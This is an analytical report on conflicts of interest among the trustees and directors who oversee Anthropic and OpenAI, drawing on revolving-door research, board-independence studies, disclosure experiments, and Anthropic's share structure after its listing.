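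An overseer who wants a later job might be lenient towards likely employers or try to display her skill, and the two views predict different behaviour before she moves. A lenient overseer would favour only her likely employers, because others cannot return the favour. She would do this more when those employers are hiring, and the decisions that favour them would turn out worse than her other decisions. An overseer who wants to display skill would do better work on every case, including those that involve a future employer. She would work hardest when jobs are plentiful or when the employer values the particular skill she is displaying.

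Talented people get more job offers, and they would outperform their colleagues even if they never thought about leaving. Good work before a move therefore doesn't prove that the prospect of a job caused it. To separate the two explanations, the better studies look for changes in job prospects that are unrelated to talent.

### Favours to a future employer

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave to work for the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to their examiners and the examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in a sample where 63% of all applications succeeded.

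A firm might get more patents because it files better applications, and examiners might want to work there for the same reason. Several findings make this unlikely to be the whole explanation:

- The office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and the result held when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared decisions by the same examiner.
- Examiners were also lenient toward firms that might have hired them. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer.
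- The effect followed the job market. It averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near the places where they had studied, which is also where they tended to find work. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

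Credit-rating analysts, who assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, showed a similar bias. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who went to work for a firm they had rated, and compared their ratings with those from other agencies. As the rent-seeking view predicts, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they switched jobs, and the study found no evidence that they did this for the other firms they rated. The effect was modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

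Katic and Kim (2024), as summarised by Charles-Cadogan, found that firms do better with a regulator when one of its staff is about to join them, and that most of the advantage comes just before the move. This timing is also consistent with the prospect of a job affecting the staff member's judgement.

### Better work before leaving

Trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, mostly did the opposite. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. In cases that involved damages, these lawyers won more in damages than their colleagues did.

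The difference was greatest for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Each additional case that the new employer had defended in the sample was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the lawyer had charged the company's chief executive personally, which can make the lawyer influential enemies. This supports the human capital view, because such firms have the most use for a lawyer who knows how to win these cases.

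On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when they joined firms with many former SEC staff. Connections are probably most valuable in these situations, so the lawyers may have had less to gain from tough enforcement.

The study also covers only what happened after the SEC had filed charges, so a lawyer who persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation would not appear in the data. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group POGO, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research inconclusive on whether the revolving door weakens the SEC.

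Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found evidence of both skill and favouritism among analysts at the rating agency Moody's. She linked the careers of 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings of complex securities issued between 2000 and 2009, many of them backed by mortgages. She measured accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later had to correct each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that arranged such securities.

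Kempf then tested whether the prospect of a job made the analysts work harder. She used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff and, separately, the departures of analysts who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. With both methods, she estimated that accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when the likelihood of being hired rose by one standard deviation. This is better evidence for the human capital view than the SEC study, because talent alone would not make the same analyst more accurate when banks started hiring.

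However, analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's securities were more likely to get a job at that bank. Kempf's 2016 working-paper version of *The Job Rating Game* also found that in their last year at Moody's, analysts who moved to banks did worse than their peers at rating their future employers' securities. Tabakovic and Wollmann found a similar pattern among patent examiners. Examiners who later left for law firms granted patents that attracted 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents did, except when the applicant was a future or likely employer.

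Research on banking gives more support to the human capital view. According to Kempf, a 2014 study of US bank regulators by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, and another they wrote with Agarwal, associated leniency with worse prospects of a job in finance. Shive and Forster found that financial firms took significantly less risk after hiring former regulators. That finding is reassuring about what former regulators do in their new jobs, but it doesn't show how they treated those firms while regulating them.

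### Which of these overseers a trustee resembles

The effects of the revolving door vary between agencies, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) points out. Anthropic's Trust has had only five departures, too few for a study like Kempf's, so any estimate of the effect on trustees has to be based on data about people in other jobs.

| Overseer | Organisations overseen | Would leniency benefit the future employer? | Can outsiders check the work? |
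|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Many law firms and their clients | Yes | Partly, through later citations |
| Rating analyst | Many borrowers or banks | Yes | Yes, through later corrections and defaults |
| SEC trial lawyer | Many companies | Usually not, because the employer is a law firm rather than the accused company | Partly, through court records |
| Anthropic trustee | One company | Yes, if Anthropic is the employer | Hardly at all |

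The evidence on SEC lawyers is the most encouraging, but their situation is quite different from a trustee's. A law firm loses nothing when a government lawyer it later hires wins a case against another firm's client. But if Anthropic hired a trustee who had blocked a director it wanted, it would be rewarding someone who had been tough on Anthropic itself.

Rating analysts are a better match, but most of their work doesn't involve a future employer. Kempf concluded that favouritism did little harm overall, because future employers' securities made up less than 10% of what these analysts rated and they did better work on the rest. A trustee who hopes to work at Anthropic has no other companies to oversee, so better work elsewhere could not offset any favouritism she showed.

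Stock analysts who take a job at a company they cover are an even closer comparison. Lourie's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* examines the reports that such analysts wrote in the year before they moved. By Kempf's account, they became more optimistic about their future employer and more pessimistic about other firms. She also cites research by Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, which found that analysts who became independent directors had been overly sympathetic to management and had made relatively poor forecasts. These analysts may not have been trying to win a board seat, though, since companies may appoint people who already admire them.

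Trustees also resemble commissioners at a government agency, who are few and senior and vote together. Charles-Cadogan cites a review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which reported that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later took industry jobs increased their support for the industry's interests by nearly 11% in their last year in office. But as deHaan and colleagues note, Dal Bó also had doubts about the older studies of these commissioners, because it is hard to separate the effect of the revolving door from the effect of their politics.

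The human capital view could still apply to a trustee. Anthropic presents itself as a careful company, and a trustee with a reputation for independence might be more useful to it than a compliant one, especially in a job that involves persuading governments. A trustee may also hope to work for a university, a foundation or a government, which would have no reason to reward her for being lenient with Anthropic.

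The trustees do most of their work in private, which makes it hard for them to show their skill to other employers. If a trustee asks excellent questions about a safety test, almost no one knows except Anthropic's executives and the other trustees, but the company knows how cooperative she has been. If the Trust published its reasons for important decisions, other employers would have a better chance to notice good work and reward it.

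A trustee could have a bias like the patent examiners' without anyone detecting it. The examiners' leniency changed the outcome of roughly one application in ten. Trustees vote on so few directors that a bias of this size might not change any votes for several years, and then change an important one.

### What an agreeable record could be worth

Suppose a trustee has a 3% chance of getting a job at the company, and the job would be worth $10 million to her over several years. If an agreeable record raises that chance to 5%, the record is worth 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, on average. (All these figures are invented.)

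An Anthropic trustee's real fee is $400,000 a year, so the agreeable record would be worth six months' pay.

Concern for her reputation may restrain her. If she is too soft on the company and people find out, she could lose other work. Her expected gain from being agreeable is then

*G* = Δ*p* × *J* − *d* × *R*

where Δ*p* is the increase in her chance of the job, *J* is what the job is worth to her, *d* is the chance that being soft on the company damages her reputation, and *R* is what that damage would cost her. If *d* is 5% and *R* is $2 million, the expected damage is $100,000 and she still comes out $100,000 ahead. If *d* is 10%, she gains nothing. A trustee near the end of a distinguished career might have a great deal of reputation to lose and little interest in another job, and she would do better by being strict.

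The $200,000 figure depends on several assumptions:

- *The job is worth $10 million more than what she would otherwise do.* If she could earn $4 million elsewhere in the same years, the agreeable record is worth $120,000.
- *Being agreeable helps.* If the executives prefer people with independent minds, agreeing with them too often lowers her chances, and the prospect of the job becomes a reason to be strict.
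- *The two percentage points come from her whole record.* Spread over ten decisions, $200,000 is only $20,000 for each.
- *She cares only about money and isn't bothered by risk.* Many people who accept such a post are already well off and want to do it properly.

It is hard to know whether being agreeable helps an overseer get hired, because outsiders rarely learn why a company chose someone. But the prospect of a job can bias judgement even when the financial gain is not large. At 2024 pay rates, patent examiners typically earned about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, and patent lawyers started at up to $160,000. A trustee who joined a leading AI company as a senior executive could gain far more than an examiner who became a patent lawyer.

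A job that pays in shares creates a further problem. In Charles-Cadogan's model, a regulator who may later join a firm holds something like a stock option, because she can take the job if the firm does well and stay away if it does badly. The payoff is

max(α*V* − *K*, 0)

where *V* is the value of the firm, α is the fraction of that value she would receive, and *K* is the pay she would give up.

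Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and the job would give her a hundred-thousandth of that, or $10 million. She would give up $4 million in current pay to take it, so she would gain $6 million. If the company adopts a risky strategy that is equally likely to raise its value to $1.8 trillion or cut it to $200 billion, its average value is still $1 trillion. She would gain $14 million if the strategy worked, and if it failed she would turn the job down and lose nothing. Her average gain therefore rises from $6 million to $7 million.

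Charles-Cadogan developed the model for financial regulators, and its calibration does not estimate how real people behave. If it also applies to the Trust, a trustee who owns no shares but hopes for a job that pays in shares could benefit when the company takes more risk, even though trustees are supposed to concentrate on extreme events.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes a future job less valuable to an overseer because she has to wait for it, which weakens her incentive to be agreeable but does not remove it. If a year's wait halved the extra chance of the job in the example above, the agreeable record would still be worth $100,000, down from $200,000.

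Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm in the preceding year. An auditor may still take such a job, but the company then has to find another accounting firm, which is enough trouble to discourage many such hires. The same penalty would not work for an AI company's oversight body, since a company that disliked its overseers might be happy to lose them.

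Evidence is mixed on whether accounting quality declines after a company hires a former auditor. deHaan and colleagues list three studies that found it stayed the same or improved, and two that found it declined.

Limits on former US officials mainly restrict whom they may try to influence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. When the SEC's former enforcement chief, Robert Khuzami, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for its clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes. *Don't Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (2025), a guide from the law firm Covington, warns that the limits have still kept former officials at some companies from doing many of the most crucial parts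 of their new jobs.

A ban on contact would do little about a trustee who joins the company, because most of her new duties would not involve lobbying the Trust. The Trust would need to ban the employment itself. It could also copy another federal rule, described in Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, which requires officials to withdraw from decisions while they negotiate a job. Unlike a cooling-off period, that rule would apply while the trustee still has a vote.

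Federal pay records show that employees care about restrictions on later work well before they leave. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) analysed the pay of 22 million federal employees. Some of these restrictions apply only to employees whose base salary exceeds a threshold, and a suspiciously large number earned just less than that. According to Charles-Cadogan's summary of the 2025 version, an estimated 49% of regulators in agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries responded to the incentive, giving up 7.4% of their potential pay to avoid the restrictions. Regulators who later moved to industry also started fewer enforcement actions and wrote rules that cost companies less to follow.

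Since 2007, US congressional staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary have had to wait a year before lobbying their former employers. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff salaries began to cluster below that level after the rule came in. A rule that covered every trustee of an AI company's oversight body would have no salary threshold to exploit, but the company could still try to get around it by offering a trustee a consulting contract or a job at an affiliated organisation.

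*Closing the Revolving Door*, Drexel LeBow's summary of research by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, suggests that the federal restrictions have little effect on either leniency or recruitment. It estimates that removing them all would increase leniency by almost 3%, save regulated companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs, and bring in 0.07% more recruits. Tightening them would reduce recruitment by an estimated 0.14%. These estimates are for ordinary federal staff under rules that nobody has tried, so they are a rough guide at best to a body with five members.

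Restrictions on later jobs could reduce effort as well as make recruitment harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results alone do not justify restrictions, because the hope of a better job may also make people work harder. Kempf raises the same concern about rating analysts. She expects less damage from a ban on joining firms the analyst has recently rated than from a ban on joining any bank.

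A rule for Anthropic's trustees could be narrower still, since it would need to exclude only one employer. Someone who runs a think tank or a charity would hardly turn down a seat on the Trust for that reason. AI safety researchers might, because so few organisations can offer them comparable work. The Trust could compensate them by continuing to pay the $400,000 fee during the one-year wait if they take no money from Anthropic.

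A one-year ban on employment would have prevented Cuéllar's move in August 2026. If he left the Trust on 4 August, the day Anthropic announced his appointment, he could not have started until August 2027. Anthropic was in several disputes with the US government and could hardly have kept the post open that long, so it would probably have hired somebody else. Under a rule like the one for former federal officials, he could have started immediately, as long as he stayed away from his former colleagues on the Trust for a while.

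The ban might also have kept him and the company from discussing the job while he still had a vote as a trustee, because both would have known that he could not start for at least a year. It would have had to cover paid advice as well, or the company could have hired him as a consultant until the year was up.

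## Whether holding no shares makes an overseer independent

When Ben Bernanke joined the Trust, Anthropic described its trustees as independent of management and investors, partly because they hold no shares. The ban on shares removes one strong temptation, but a trustee may still run an organisation that wants Anthropic's money, be friends with its executives, or feel grateful to the people who chose her.

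### What the ban removes and what it leaves

KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion when Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. At that valuation, a decision that raised the share price by 1% would gain stockholders $15 billion in total. Someone with 0.001% of the shares would gain $150,000, while a trustee with no shares would gain nothing.

Now suppose she runs a charity to which Anthropic gives $5 million a year. The gift does not make her richer, but if it stopped, she might have to close clinics and dismiss staff. She could easily care more about that than about $150,000 of her own. Her motive would be admirable, but the charity's funding would still be a secondary interest, because the Trust relies on her to judge Anthropic, not to raise money from it.

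Money that an overseer gives away is less of a worry. Reed Hastings's gift to Bowdoin College gave Anthropic no influence over him. His business posts could matter more. The Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) reports that when he joined Anthropic's board, he was chairman of Netflix and a director of Bloomberg, the financial data and media company. Either company might buy AI models, and Bloomberg's journalists write about Anthropic. These posts are not evidence that he has favoured anyone.

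### Where Anthropic's trustees and directors work

Two of the four trustees, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), run organisations that depend on donors. The other two, Bernanke at Brookings and Christopher Stubbs at Harvard, are not responsible for balancing their institutions' budgets.

Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment does not mention whether the company or its founders give money to any trustee's employer. One possible source of such money is the $200 million Anthropic has committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, for which economists at Brookings or Harvard would be natural applicants. CNAS takes money from companies and foundations and publishes a list of its donors, so outsiders can check at least that employer. Under a programme that Fortune (2026) described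 in June, Anthropic promised at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each and free use of Claude. Grants that small are unlikely to change how the head of a large charity votes.

Vas Narasimhan, a director chosen by the Trust, has a more valuable outside job as chief executive of Novartis. He joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, the same month it bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for $400 million in stock, as Financial Express reported. Anthropic has since launched a product called Claude Science and set up a molecular biology laboratory. Novartis could become its customer, partner or competitor. Narasimhan is useful to Anthropic because he knows about medicines, and his post at Novartis does not show that he puts Novartis first. But he could hardly advise Anthropic impartially on whether to develop a drug that would compete with one of Novartis's. If the two companies competed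 on a large enough scale, he might have to give up one of his posts, because section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, restricts people from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies.

A tie of this sort may already have led one of the Trust's directors to resign. Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. This is only a guess, but a reasonable one, because IBM, which sells its own AI models, had agreed in December 2025 to buy Confluent, the company Kreps ran.

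### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

Anthropic will soon have much more to give away if stockholders approve giving 5% of the company's shares to its Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the fund's shares would be worth $75 billion, close to the Gates Foundation's endowment at the end of 2024.

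The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic had not yet published the baseline, how it would calculate the steps, or any ceiling on the stake. The size of the stake depends heavily on how the steps are calculated. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company's value doubles to $3 trillion. If each step is half of the baseline, the company has reached two steps, and the fund could hold 9% of the shares, worth $270 billion. If each step is 50% more than the last, the company has reached only one, because the second comes at $3.375 trillion, and the fund could hold 7%, worth $210 billion.

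The founders' own giving may be even larger. They have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their share donations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* puts the total set aside for public purposes at roughly 20% of the company. Subtracting the fund's 5% leaves about 15%, or $225 billion at the same valuation.

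These gifts could do an enormous amount of good. They would also make the executives whom the trustees oversee some of the largest donors in the world, and several trustees have come from organisations that depend on donations. The head of a charity may think about a possible grant even if no founder mentions one.

Shah has the most complicated position, since he runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust and will help manage the fund. If the fund considered a grant to his charity, he would have an interest on both sides, but he could stay out of that decision. The conflict is less obvious when Anthropic's directors decide whether the fund receives more shares. The Trust elects most of them, so a director who wanted another term could try to please Shah by voting for a larger fund. Holding these posts together does not prove bias, and the fund is too new for anyone to have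 seen such a vote.

Few safeguards were public when Anthropic announced the fund. Anthropic said the fund would not use its shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. It also promised to disclose the fund's governance in the following months and to publish a report on its public benefit work. It had not said who could receive money or how it would handle an application from a trustee's employer.

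The fund's legal form makes such rules more important. US tax law bars a private foundation from most financial dealings with its insiders. Anthropic chose a limited liability company that it wholly owns, because this lets it switch between different kinds of giving. Those tax rules do not cover such a company, so Anthropic would have to write its own. It could refuse grants to any organisation that a trustee or director leads, and the founders could promise the same for their personal donations, which the fund's rules would not cover. A total ban might keep money from a good health charity because of who runs it. Anthropic could avoid that by letting outsiders with no connection to the Trust decide on those applications.

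### Outside businesses at OpenAI

Several directors of the OpenAI Foundation run or helped to start businesses that deal with AI companies.

| Director | Outside business | How it could create a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents | Sierra uses AI developers' models and could compete with OpenAI's own agents |
| Adam D'Angelo | Quora, whose Poe service offers many companies' chatbots | Poe depends on OpenAI's models and competes with ChatGPT for users |
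| Zico Kolter | Gray Swan AI, a security company he co-founded | It tests AI models and has had AI developers as customers |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, part of the investment firm BlackRock | It invests in data centres through a partnership that OpenAI's competitor xAI joined in 2025 |
| David Vélez and Robin Vince | Nubank and BNY | Both companies are OpenAI customers |

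None of these ties proves bias, and people without them would probably know less about the industry. But suspicion can do harm even without proof. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, some commentators suggested that D'Angelo had wanted to protect Poe, because OpenAI had announced a store for custom chatbots eleven days earlier. No evidence has emerged that this was his motive, but he could not easily disprove it, and the board had given the public little explanation of its decision.

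Taylor has said that he will recuse himself where the interests of Sierra and OpenAI overlap. That should work for a contract between the two companies. Recusal is harder to apply to decisions about which products OpenAI will build, since OpenAI can expand into almost any business that uses AI, including Sierra's. A chair who withdrew from every such decision would miss much of the board's work on strategy.

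A person who holds no shares in a company may still have a financial interest in its decisions. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal estimated the following year that his investments in other companies were worth at least $2.8 billion, and some of these companies did business with OpenAI or hoped to. For example, Wired reported that OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to spend $51 million on chips from Rain, a start-up in which Altman had invested.

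OpenAI handled a later case more openly. When it announced a partnership with the discussion site Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. This was much better than letting Altman negotiate with a company he partly owned, but the chief operating officer reported to Altman and knew what he owned. When a chief executive withdraws, the decision often passes to people whose careers depend on him, so the approval of directors who do not work for him matters more than his absence from the talks.

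In April 2025 Altman stepped down as chairman of Oklo, a nuclear power company, partly so that it could explore supplying OpenAI without a conflict of interest.

### Friends, and directors who arrive under the chief executive

Many of the people who now run or oversee Anthropic and OpenAI knew one another long before they took these posts. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

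This disclosure was unusually frank, and it let readers judge the grant for themselves, but Karnofsky was still just as close to people who worked at the company he was about to oversee. He later married Daniela Amodei, and he joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

Anthropic's founding trustees, who included Christiano, all had connections to the same funders. Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. Kanika Bahl's charity, Evidence Action, had received grants on GiveWell's recommendation. Zach Robinson had worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded the research centre that Jason Matheny started at Georgetown University. These connections do not prove that any of the five went easy on Anthropic. Few people took the dangers of AI seriously before 2020, and most of those who did were bound to meet.

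Research on ordinary companies suggests that such closeness changes how boards behave. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) studied boards of the largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. It looked for social ties between directors and the chief executive, such as a shared university, military service, home region or academic discipline. By the conventional test, which covers only financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent. Counting social ties as well reduced this to 62%. The boards that remained independent paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to results, and were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor performance.

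These are correlations, and a common background is only a rough sign of friendship. Stubbs and Dario Amodei both trained as physicists, which would count as something in common on this measure even if they had never met. The study also concerns executive pay, which is quite different from the safety of an AI model. But it is useful because it shows a difference among directors who had all passed the usual test of independence.

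Gratitude may have a similar effect. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the proportion of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office, on the theory that they are more likely to feel loyal to him. As that proportion rose, boards became less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results and paid him more. Formally independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive seemed to be weaker monitors than those who had joined before him.

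By this measure, every outside director and trustee at Anthropic is co-opted, because Dario Amodei has led the company since it began. At OpenAI, D'Angelo is the only director besides Altman who was on the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019. The measure probably overstates the problem at Anthropic, since the trustees, not Amodei, chose most of the outside directors. But one of the Trust's directors needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders were expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. That director will therefore owe her seat partly to people she is supposed to oversee.

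### How stock exchanges and courts test independence

Legal tests of independence apply to directors, not to Anthropic's trustees, but they show which ties other institutions take seriously. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if she has worked for the company in the past three years, or if it paid her more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for anything except her work on the board. Family ties to the company's executives also disqualify her.

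Under another part of the Nasdaq test, a director fails if she is an executive of an organisation that trades with the company and the payments exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's yearly revenue, whichever is more. The rule also covers donations, so the head of a charity with an income of $200 million could accept up to $10 million a year from the company without failing this part. If Novartis paid to use Claude, its payments could reach 5% of Anthropic's revenue before Narasimhan failed. The board must also decide whether any other relationship would interfere with a director's judgement, but this means directors are assessing their own colleagues.

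A director who owns shares can still count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing the company's duties. These rules mainly protect stockholders, so they treat a director's shares as harmless or even helpful. Anthropic takes the opposite view and bans its trustees from holding shares. Somebody could therefore pass Nasdaq's test and still be a poor choice for the Trust. The test also covers only payments from the company, so a trustee's charity could receive a large sum from the founders personally without affecting the result.

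Delaware's courts have at times considered much more than money when judging independence. In the Oracle case of 2003, stockholders accused Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle, and three other directors of selling shares on inside information. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the lawsuit should go ahead, and they recommended ending it. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had once taught one of the two new directors. Another had given Stanford millions of dollars, and Ellison had also donated to the university and was considering a much larger gift.

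Both investigators had secure jobs that did not depend on raising money, and the judge, Leo Strine, did not find that they had acted in bad faith. He still ruled that they had failed to prove their independence. He wrote that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus", meaning that people also act out of friendship, loyalty and a wish to be accepted.

Anthropic has a milder version of the Stanford overlap. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, earned his physics doctorate at Harvard while Stubbs was a professor there. They may hardly have known each other, and the overlap is not evidence of bias. A gift from the founders to Shah's charity would be more serious than Ellison's gifts to Stanford, because raising money is part of Shah's job.

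The Oracle decision has limited reach. Strine required the two professors to prove their independence because Oracle had given them the power to end a lawsuit. In most cases, the stockholders who sue must show that a director lacks independence. In 2004 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against a stockholder who cited directors' friendships with Martha Stewart, their company's founder. The court held that moving in the same social circle was not enough to cast doubt on the directors' independence. In 2019, in a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the court found reason to doubt the independence of a director who owed his career to the founding family, which had also helped to get a college building named after him.

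Delaware made such challenges harder in March 2025. If the board of a listed company decides that a director meets the stock exchange's test, courts must now generally presume that she is disinterested in a transaction to which she is not a party. A stockholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Under the law, being nominated or elected by someone with an interest in the transaction is not, by itself, evidence against a director. Courts can still consider a close friendship, but stockholders will need detailed facts about it early in a case, when they usually know least. Courts will give very little weight to a director's gratitude for her board seat. The law has moved away from the findings of *Co-opted Boards*.

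### What disclosure and recusal can repair

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, but it can make the resulting bias worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had studied the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Advisers rewarded for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it.

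The estimators discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less money than estimators who had been told nothing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore think some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, while others felt free to mislead people they had warned.

A trustee votes on directors, mostly in private. Her vote is not a number, so a reader who learns that her charity has received $5 million from a founder cannot adjust it to correct for possible bias. She may also feel that disclosing the gift fulfills her duty.

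Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In later experiments, reported in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who knew they would have to disclose it mostly chose not to have one. The Trust could use this effect by publishing a yearly list of all payments from Anthropic, its fund and its founders to organisations that trustees lead. A trustee who knew a donation would be listed might turn it down, and other people could object before the next one. US securities rules already make listed companies disclose dealings above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Those rules cover payments to trustees' employers less fully, and a founder's personal gift to a charity could easily fall outside them.

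Recusal can deal with a conflict that affects a few identifiable decisions. Shah can leave the room when the fund considers his charity, and Narasimhan can do so when Anthropic's board discusses Novartis. Some of Anthropic's rules seem to anticipate such conflicts. The chief executive normally breaks ties on the board, but according to loops he cannot when he has a conflict of interest in the vote. Someone who does not report to him should decide whether he has one.

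A close friendship with the chief executive is different, because nearly every important decision the Trust makes affects him. A trustee who withdrew from all those decisions would have little left to do, so the Trust would do better to choose someone else.

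## Whether the company can override its overseers

Anthropic's executives cannot dismiss a trustee, but its seven co-founders can end the Trust if they all agree and enough stockholders support them. The founders will probably also have a veto over one of the four directors the Trust puts on the board. At OpenAI, two state attorneys general set conditions that protect the nonprofit parent's powers, but no public official has a similar role at Anthropic.

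### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83 the night before, above the $70 to $78 range it had set earlier that month, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) also reported. A private sale to Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies raised another $26 billion.

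The public bought a share of Anthropic's future profits but very little power over its leaders. In its October filing, Anthropic described five classes of common stock with very unequal financial and voting rights.

| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
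| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | The election and removal of Class T directors | No |

General stockholder matters include the election of every director outside Class T. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, but they cannot vote any Class N shares in those stakes. A Class N share usually becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

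Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to vote the Class F share. Any four of the seven founders therefore control the share's vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Dario and Daniela Amodei would need only two of the other five to agree with them.

The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. According to Financial Express, the revised prospectus lists about 1.7 billion shares under their names, including some stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei only votes on behalf of other people. The valuation at listing implies roughly 13 billion shares outstanding, so the founders have about 13% of them. If they also have about 13% of the Class A votes, their combined share of the general vote is a little over 56%.

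The founders cannot use this majority, however large, to vote out the Trust's directors, because the general vote does not cover Class T seats. They need some other way to influence those directors.

### The seventh board seat

Accounts seem to differ on how many directors the Trust elects. In the filing, Class T directors make up a majority of the authorised seats, which means at least four of seven, and The Tech Portal also counts four. But La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the Trust directly elects only three directors and other stockholders elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

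Both counts can therefore be right, because the Trust has four seats but can choose freely for only three of them. This fits Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, in which filling one of the four seats needs additional approval.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can remove the director |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust | The Trust |
| 3 | Stockholders generally, with Founder LLC holding 50.1% of the vote | The same stockholders |
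| 1 | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent |

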